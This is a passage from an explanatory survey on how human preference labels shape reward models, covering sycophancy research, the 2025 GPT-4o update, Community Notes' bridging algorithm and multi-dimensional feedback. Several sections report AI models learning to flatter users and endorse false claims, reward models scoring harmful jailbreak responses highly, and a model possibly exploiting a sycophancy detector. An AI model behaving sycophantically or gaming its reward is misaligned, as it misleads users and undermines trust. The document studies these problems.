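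Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much benefit users could lose this way. They assumed that each user's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and compared the average benefit of the best possible response with that of the response a training method would favour. If users choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each makes one comparison, then for any method there is some population for which the best response is about 2.5 times as good as the one the method favours. For very consistent users, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the best any method can guarantee. It can be much worse when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't show how much real users lose.

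### Merging two known criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context using real preference data. They took comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of these comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves, without including which question each rater had answered. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

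| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned most of the information about helpfulness in the labels, but for a quarter of the jailbreaks it still scored the harmful response higher. A developer with two separate scores could reject any response that scored badly for harm, however helpful it was. The criterion behind each label was known here, but when raters choose their own criteria, a developer would first have to infer them, which the next section discusses.

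### Do raters reward agreement and confidence?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for the criteria behind ordinary preference labels. It used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and used those features to predict which response the rater had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

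Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which response would win, but truthful responses were also more likely to win. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

The team also compared responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each sycophantic response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the results show that very persuasive falsehoods can win, but not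 how often falsehoods ordinarily do.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against that reward model, but sycophancy was already present when training began. Using the reward model to pick the best of several responses reduced two of the three kinds measured.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found a weak and uneven preference for agreement, which is consistent with this. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the gap in favour of agreeable responses rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. They also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong. They didn't train any models on the human preference labels, so they couldn't check whether this happens.

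In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses overall and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less.

They then instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although this may be because better responses sounded more confident.

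The crowdworkers who missed these errors had been asked specifically whether each response was factually incorrect, so asking about errors separately didn't solve the problem. Their answers also showed signs of a halo effect. When the researchers swapped in a response to a different prompt, crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but were also more likely to say it contained factual errors.

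### How training amplifies a small preference

If raters slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, the trained model can develop a strong tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds of each response by exp(β × reward). The number β measures how strongly reward influences training, and is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker.

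Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. The odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.41 above every correction, the gap from the 60–40 split, training changes the odds as follows:

| β | Odds of agreement | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
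| 5 | 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14 | 94% |

So if 60% of raters prefer responses that agree with the false claim, the trained model can end up agreeing with it almost every time. But if the original model never agreed with the claim, training would have nothing to amplify.

Real rewards vary from response to response. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the user score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase it, even if corrections score higher on average.

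They also trace the average gap back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction are positive. Agreeing responses can therefore score lower on average even if they are more likely to win in most match-ups. Suppose agreement has a 55% chance of winning in nine match-ups out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.20 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, for an average of −0.28.

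To see how often agreement earns a higher reward in practice, the team took questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing responses did on about 30–40%.

The researchers then had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where rewards favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence for the amplification step but weaker evidence that raters caused the bias, because the experiment started with already trained reward models and did not examine the preferences used to train them.

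Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the example above, it would be 0.41, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 20%. They haven't tested this penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy. Their penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

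They also suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person may share the misconception. They haven't tested this either, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

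In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said the clicks were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So GPT-4o was trained on several signals, and part of the problem was how OpenAI combined them.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway, partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable responses as the new reward signal.

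The company called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report how much weight the clicks had, or what happened when it trained the model without them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, which makes the effect of the clicks harder to isolate. The episode makes it plausible that users' votes can push a model towards flattery, but doesn't show how much of the change they caused.

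### The case for overall preferences

Someone who wants advice has to accept some balance of accuracy, warmth and brevity. An overall preference records the balance a rater chose, including qualities a developer didn't think to list. If separate scores replace it, someone else has to choose how to weight them.

*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) ranked seven attributes for product search by importance, so that matching the intended audience counted for more than matching a requested colour. A model that scored each attribute and combined the results picked the preferred product only 38.8% of the time, worse than guessing. A model trained on overall relevance was right 82.5% of the time. This shows that a sensible-looking list of criteria can perform badly, although the preferences were a judge's labels, not shoppers' own choices, and the paper blames the attribute scores more than the weights.

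Sharma and colleagues' study suggests that this isn't inevitable, since their 23 features predicted choices about as well as a reward model did. But they fitted each feature's weight to overall preferences, so even a developer who collects separate scores may need some overall preferences to learn how people balance the qualities being scored.

Overall ratings also partly match what people say they value. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who called a quality relatively important gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants thought had that quality. This relationship disappeared when the researchers measured the qualities with simple features of the text, so a poor measure can make people's priorities look irrelevant to their choices.

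Overall preferences aren't very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the study didn't test whether ratings of separate dimensions would be more stable.

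### When merging does no harm

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of AI judges, distinguishes between perceiving how two responses differ and deciding which differences matter most. The defence of overall preferences concerns only that decision, so it is no reason to trust a preference based on a mistaken perception.

If everyone perceives the responses correctly and gives accuracy twice the weight of tone, a single score equal to 2 × accuracy + tone ranks responses as they would. The weights can even vary by topic, because the reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that accuracy matters more for medical questions than for birthday poems. Raters can also disagree without distorting the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution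 for every response, under a mild further condition. Differences caused by passing moods might roughly meet this requirement. The disagreement between the tone and accuracy raters doesn't, because it depends on which response is charming and which is accurate.

Merging the dimensions into one comparison does the most harm when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, or when a developer later needs to weight the dimensions differently from the raters. Separate judgements can help in both cases, because they show when a rater noticed an error and preferred the response anyway. If the rater missed the error, the separate accuracy rating will be wrong too, and the developer needs a rater with the knowledge, time or tools to find it.

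## Can separate dimensions be recovered from single votes afterwards?

Separate dimensions can be partly recovered from single votes. If the same people rate many items, a statistical model can estimate how much of an item's support comes from people who share its viewpoint. Other methods compare the text of preferred and rejected responses to find the main ways they differ. Neither approach needs extra questions, but someone still has to work out what each recovered dimension means, and some dimensions can't be separated.

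### How Community Notes separates viewpoint from helpfulness

Raters on X's Community Notes give each note a single rating: helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until February 2022, the system displayed notes that a large enough majority called helpful. X then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Its core model predicts each rating as:

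Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a viewpoint scale by the note's position. It raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) defines i_n as the helpfulness that raters' viewpoints and leniency don't explain.

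The model starts with small random positions and adjusts every term to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together, even though the model has no data on their politics.

Suppose 100 equally lenient people rate two notes. The model has placed 90 of the people at +1 and 10 at −1, and μ is 0.4.

| Note | Helpful ratings at +1 | Helpful ratings at −1 | Total | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
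|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bridging | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 in the larger camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 in the smaller one. Both notes would have passed the old majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives that rule's cut-off as 84% helpful ratings. The bridging rule requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, so only the second note would appear.

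If only one camp has rated a note, we can't tell from the ratings whether the note is helpful or merely partisan. The model then relies on a penalty for large values to separate the two. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses the same penalties as X's public code, which are 0.15 times the square of a note's helpfulness and 0.03 times the square of its viewpoint. If ten people with a viewpoint of +1 all call a note helpful, its helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to about 0.6. The total penalty is smallest when helpfulness is 0.1 and viewpoint is 0.5, so the note stays hidden until people in the other camp support it.

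The helpfulness term, i_n, reflects more than accuracy. It also rises when both camps enjoy confident writing or share a false belief, because the model removes only what divides raters.

### Whose ratings count

X's full system has further conditions. A note needs at least five ratings, and its viewpoint term must be smaller than 0.5 in either direction. X also scores raters by how often they match the final verdict, using a formula in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*:

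Rater score = (s − 10h)/t

Here t is the number of valid ratings someone has made, and s is how many of those matched the note's final label. h is the number of notes they rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse. For newer notes, a rating is normally valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a label. This stops people from improving their scores by copying known results.

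Raters need at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66 to count in a second round of scoring. A rater who matched eight labels out of ten scores 0.8 and qualifies. If that rater had also endorsed one abusive note, the score would be (8 − 10)/10 = −0.2. Note writers must also have about five helpful notes for each unhelpful one.

Like Slashdot's metamoderation, this rewards agreement with the community's verdict, even though that verdict may be wrong. In September 2022, X also began requiring new contributors to match enough verdicts before writing notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in the minority camp moved towards the majority after this change, and their average distance from zero fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between viewpoint match and rating fell from 0.79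 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. But Bertani and colleagues found that raters had been growing less polarised since March 2022, before the new requirement, and suggest that the bridging algorithm encouraged them to judge notes more fairly. Both studies found changes among people who were active throughout, so newcomers can't fully explain the changes. The ratings alone don't show whether these people became fairer or got better at guessing the outcome.

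Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint. A rater who consistently dissented would keep their influence. This weighting predicted new ratings better than X's method, but it can also give weight to raters who are consistently wrong.

### Results and criticisms

Notes can reduce the spread of misleading posts if they appear quickly. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. According to Bertani and colleagues, the average displayed note appears 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours.

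Evidence that bridging selects better notes is weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 10.85% of the notes that had enough ratings to analyse. Some of the others were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so this figure doesn't show how many good notes the rule hides. The rate varied by topic, from 27.2% for scams and fraud to 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. A rule that requires agreement between camps will tend to publish a smaller share of notes on topics that divide them more, even if some of those notes are accurate.

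Organised groups may also be able to remove notes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals from that channel and another.

### More than one kind of disagreement

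X's model places each person on a single viewpoint scale. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one scale was enough by fitting models with different numbers of scales and predicting ratings they had held back.

| Viewpoint scales | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

Adding a second scale noticeably improved predictions, but a third barely helped. Checking predictions matters because a model will fit patterns even in noise. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, the second scale still accounted for about half the variation in the notes' fitted positions, but it no longer improved predictions.

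They also estimated people's positions without using notes about COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on these topics. The second scale again reduced the error, which suggests it captures something about the raters and not just the subject of a note.

A second scale could reveal disagreements that the first one misses. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people on the main scale, X published 71.5% of those that were also least divisive on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it. Adding the second scale to X's model wouldn't by itself get more of these divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores were low with or without it. X would have to decide whether support from one side of the second scale should count for more.

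### Why repeated ratings help

The previous section's 60–40 split between a charming response and an accurate one could come from raters with fixed criteria or from raters who all waver. The two cases look different if each person judges two such pairs:

| Raters | Charming both times | Accurate both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a fixed criterion | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 0.6² = 36% | 0.4² = 16% | 48% |

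Real raters would fall between these extremes, so more than two judgements from each rater would be useful. The developer would also need to record who gave each label. A million labels from a million people would reveal less about their individual criteria than a million labels from 10,000 people who each judged 100 pairs.

Community Notes shows the benefit of having many ratings from each person. When Andreou and Sirivianos plotted all raters on the main scale, they saw one cluster, because the penalty pulls the scores of people who have given few ratings towards zero. Two camps appeared when they included only people who had given at least 50 ratings.

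Repeated ratings can also show how well someone judges quality. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) added a number for how strongly each person's ratings respond to a note's quality. They estimated it separately from two halves of each person's ratings and found it was a stable trait. On heavily viewed notes, the new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing one.

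However, a minority of very active raters supply most of the ratings, so the recovered scales may describe them better than everyone else.

### Training language models on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training a language model to write notes that bridge disagreements. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and the Community Notes formula would turn those predictions into a helpfulness score, used as the reward. Notes that appeal only to the larger camp wouldn't get a high reward, but the language model could still learn to repeat errors that both camps believe.

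The proposal calls this "reinforcement learning from community feedback" and presents it as a research agenda, without results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model with a method of the same name, but its feedback comes from citations of scientific papers, not Community Notes.

Community Notes ratings already help select AI-written notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest revisions. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a separate evaluation of AI note writers, found that AI notes used 304 ratings per successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. This suggests that AI can write notes that pass the bridging rule, but it doesn't show that training on the ratings would improve them.

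### Finding dimensions in preference data

The Community Notes model needs several people to rate each note. Most preference datasets contain few judgements of any one pair, so researchers have looked for dimensions in the responses instead. One such method is Decomposed Reward Models, from *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

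They use a language model or reward model to convert each prompt and response into a list of thousands of numbers, called features. For each of 550,000 labelled pairs, they subtract the rejected response's features from the preferred response's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a separate reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

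The preference labels have little effect on which directions the method finds. Suppose the preferred response is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less warm, a difference of (2, −1). The method uses the squares and product of these numbers, which are 4, 1 and −2. If the rater had preferred the other response, the difference would be (−2, 1), which gives the same three values. Labels affect the result only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. The method therefore mainly finds how responses differ, whether or not people care about those differences.

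Labels matter more in the next step, when the method adapts to a particular user or quality. It tests every direction on a few labelled examples and gives more weight to those that predict them well:

Weight of direction j = exp(−L_j)/sum of exp(−L) over all directions

L_j is the direction's average prediction error on those examples, so a smaller error gives a larger weight.

Some directions matched recognisable qualities. With the smaller of two reward models, one direction scored the funnier response higher in 96% of test pairs, compared with 69% for a single score trained on the same data. The same direction was among the best for user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and creativity, so directions and qualities didn't match one to one.

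These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 100 directions using the test pairs themselves. With 80 pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would get about 64% right, so luck can't explain the 96%, but it could explain some smaller gains.

It is fairer to test whether a weighted combination works on new pairs. The table compares the single score with 100 random directions and 100 directions from the analysis. The random column shows the better of two versions. RPR tests preferences for particular qualities, such as humour, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning.

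| Test | Base model | Single score | Random directions | Decomposed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR | Llama3-8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench | Llama3-8B | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The decomposed directions did best every time, but random ones achieved 72% of the gain in the first row. Both methods could adjust to five examples of each quality on RPR and 15 on RewardBench, while the single score couldn't. Much of the improvement therefore came from having examples of the quality being tested. The paper also reports a 26% improvement over a single score when an ordinary language model supplied the features, but its table shows a rise from 74.6% to 79.6%, or about 7%. The 26% matches the comparison with random directions.

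Luo and colleagues didn't examine each direction to work out what it meant. Some of their training labels came from GPT models instead of people, so the directions don't reflect only human preferences.

### Giving the dimensions names

Researchers can label the features they find in preference data. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes work by Movva and colleagues (2025) as a "bottom-up" version of this, starting from datasets that already contain human judgements. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead start with possible reasons for a choice.

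A language model, not the raters, writes these reasons. It reads pairs of options, gives arguments for choosing each one, and groups the arguments into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It then judges which option in each pair ranks higher on each dimension. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn those judgements into scores, then find the direction in the text's features that best predicts the scores for each dimension.

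They tested the method on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Each person made 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted a person's other choices more accurately than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as principal component analysis, so naming the dimensions didn't reduce accuracy.

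Some participants could also correct the model's guesses about their reasons. After each choice, they saw statements about three dimensions and could keep or remove each one. This improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas, but accuracy for films fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. Other participants could change each guess to one of five levels, which ranged from "skip" to "love" in the film version. This improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

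Participants preferred summaries of their tastes that used their corrections, even when the corrections hadn't improved predictions. People's approval of an explanation therefore doesn't prove that it is right. The five-level form, like Qunar's hotel form, also had an answer already selected, so some people may have accepted guesses without considering them.

The method looks less promising for chatbot responses, which the researchers didn't test on people. Its 15 dimensions, including conciseness, clarity and depth, captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The dimensions for chatbot responses also overlapped more. People may not care about most differences between two texts, so low coverage may not be a problem, but only a test with human choices would show whether the method had found the differences that matter to them.

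### What the data can't separate

Different sets of dimensions can fit the same choices equally well. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 3 and completeness a weight of 1, and a response scores 2 for accuracy and 4 for completeness. Its total is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. We could instead use general quality (accuracy plus completeness) and a preference for accuracy over completeness (accuracy minus completeness). The rater's values are then 4 and 2, and the response's are 6 and −2. Halving the sum of the products gives the same total:

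(4 × 6 + 2 × (−2))/2 = 10

The two descriptions agree for every rater and response, so no number of choices can show which is right. Principal component analysis avoids the ambiguity by choosing the directions with the most variation. If accuracy and completeness vary equally and usually rise together, it chooses their sum and difference, even if raters think about those two qualities themselves.

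The same problem makes the second scale in Community Notes hard to name. Andreou and Sirivianos call it trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it. But in their test on unfamiliar topics, the second scale correlated equally weakly with both of the original scales, at 0.26 in absolute value. The evidence that a second scale exists is good, but the evidence that it measures trust in institutions is much weaker.

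Qualities that always occur together are even harder to separate. Suppose every response that is one point more accurate is also one point longer. If a rater gives accuracy a weight of a and length a weight of b, the longer response's advantage is a + b. A rater who cares only about accuracy (a = 1, b = 0) will make the same choices as one who cares only about length (a = 0, b = 1). Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits both a preference for Brown's small classes and a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet, though we assume the first.

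Repeated ratings can't separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length if the more accurate response is also the longer one in every pair. A developer could add pairs that break this pattern, such as a short, accurate response and a long, inaccurate one, or ask the rater which quality mattered.

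## Do separate human judgements produce better reward models?

There is little evidence that separate judgements produce a more accurate reward model than overall ones for the same human effort. In the closest comparison, training on four specific ratings as well as an overall one slightly lowered the reward model's score. Separate judgements often help when developers add them to existing overall preferences, but other extra labels might have helped as much. The clearest benefit of separate scores is that a developer can change how much each quality counts.

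### What a fair test needs

A fair test would draw responses from the same pool, spend the same amount on raters and train the same model, changing only the form of the feedback. With a fixed budget, asking more questions about each pair of responses means rating fewer pairs. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 judgements.

| Form of feedback | Pairs covered | Labels for each pair |
|---|---|---|
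| One rater gives an overall preference | 10,000 | One, right about 84% of the time |
| Five raters each give an overall preference | 2,000 | A majority verdict, right about 97% of the time |
| One rater judges five dimensions | 2,000 | Five, one for each dimension |

The percentages are rough estimates based on InstructGPT's contractors, who agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair has a right answer and each contractor finds it with probability p, two contractors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. A majority vote removes much of the random error, but it doesn't help when raters disagree because they care about different things.

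A fair budget should count time or money, because counting judgements overstates the work of collecting separate ones. A rater needs to read each pair only once, however many questions follow. If reading takes four minutes and each answer takes one, then in 50,000 minutes raters could give overall judgements on 10,000 pairs or judge about 5,600 pairs on five dimensions.

Separate judgements could provide more information about each pair. Five yes-or-no answers can form 32 patterns and a single answer only two, but raters who give the same answer to all five questions provide no more information than a single answer would. Separate judgements could also be less noisy if raters find "Is this sentence false?" easier to answer consistently than "Which response is better?" They also let a developer adjust the weight of each dimension later, though a benchmark that checks only which response scores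 higher overall does not measure this benefit.

### Marking errors in a text

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was an early and fairly well-matched test. Raters read a model's answer to a factual question and passages containing the relevant information. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; false or unsupported sentences; and information missing from the answer as a whole. The team trained a separate reward model for each of these three types of error.

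The same raters also compared the overall quality of four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. But raters marked errors in only one answer per question, so the two methods didn't use exactly the same answers.

The researchers then trained two copies of T5-large, a small language model, one with each kind of feedback. On 200 test questions, raters judged the answers from the copy trained on marked errors more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. That copy also made fewer factual errors. The overall ratings were closer, with its answer rated better on 61 questions, worse on 49 and tied on the rest. If the two copies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time.

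Even the clearer gains may not come from separating the dimensions, because the raters also marked where each error was. The team could therefore reward most qualities phrase by phrase or sentence by sentence, while the overall preference model gave one reward at the end. A second experiment, with toxicity as the only dimension, suggests that location matters. The toxicity score was 0.081 with a reward after each sentence, compared with 0.130 with one reward for the whole text.

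There was some evidence that separate judgements are less noisy. Raters agreed more about each type of error than about overall preferences. The reward model for completeness also picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, while the overall model picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. But the two models predicted different things, and completeness may be easier to predict without being a better guide to what people want.

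The evidence for control is more direct. The team changed the weight on relevance and left the other weights alone:

| Weight on relevance | Phrases scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |

Doubling the weight made answers about a third shorter and more relevant, but less factual and complete. A single overall score doesn't allow this adjustment. The relevance, factuality and completeness scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they show that training responded to the weights but not whether readers would notice the difference. The researchers also read 30 examples and found that 24 followed the pattern.

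### The HelpSteer ratings

Researchers at NVIDIA have tested separate ratings in a series of datasets. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters score each response on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They wanted to stop reward models from mistaking length for quality.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, but had at least three people rate each response, compared with one in HelpSteer. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. The final dataset contains 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. In the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

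| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Correctness shares about 89% of its variation with helpfulness (0.943²), so it adds little information beyond the overall rating. Verbosity and complexity add information, but mostly about qualities that had little to do with how helpful raters found a response. Most coherence scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to learn from and tends to lower both coherence figures.

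The link between correctness and helpfulness may also be partly a halo effect. Each published rating is the average of three raters' scores, which is more reliable than a single rater's score. If we treat the agreement figures as reliabilities, the averages have a reliability of about 3 × 0.79/(1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. Applying the earlier correction for unreliability then gives a correlation of 0.943/0.92, slightly above the maximum of 1. The same people rated both qualities, so correlated errors in their ratings could explain this.

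More specific questions do not always get less noisy answers. Wu and colleagues' raters agreed more on specific errors than on overall preferences, but HelpSteer2's raters agreed less on coherence, complexity and verbosity than on helpfulness. A question such as "Does this sentence contradict the passage?" has a clearer answer than a request to rate complexity from 0 to 4.

A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for one trained on the overall preferences in HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues attributed part of this difference to HelpSteer2's separate ratings for five attributes. But the same model scored only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which rates the same five attributes. Careful rating and better responses therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of attributes.

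### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

The team later ran a much better comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). After scoring each pair of HelpSteer2 responses, raters said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers released these preferences and trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on different parts of the feedback.

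| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Overall preferences, direction only | 91.5% |
| Overall preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

Adding the four specific ratings lowered the score by 0.6 points. A score of 93% on RewardBench's 2,985 items has a standard error of roughly half a point, so we can't conclude that the extra ratings did harm. But the comparison favoured them in one respect, because the researchers chose the weights for combining the five scores by checking performance on RewardBench itself. The weights ranged from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A full search at that spacing covers more than four million combinations, and the best one still scored lower than helpfulness alone.

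This result helps decide which ratings to train on, but not which to collect, because the helpfulness ratings came from people who had also rated correctness and the other attributes. Answering those questions may have made them more careful. To test that, a developer would need a second group of raters who saw only the helpfulness question.

Weighting preferences by their strength added 1.2 points. A "much better" label counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Recording strength takes little extra effort.

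Combining ratings with preferences gave the best result of the five. Preferences can capture differences that are too small for a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. To check whether a second round of training was enough by itself, the team converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and trained on those instead. The score was lower, at 92.9%, so the new preference labels seem to have helped.

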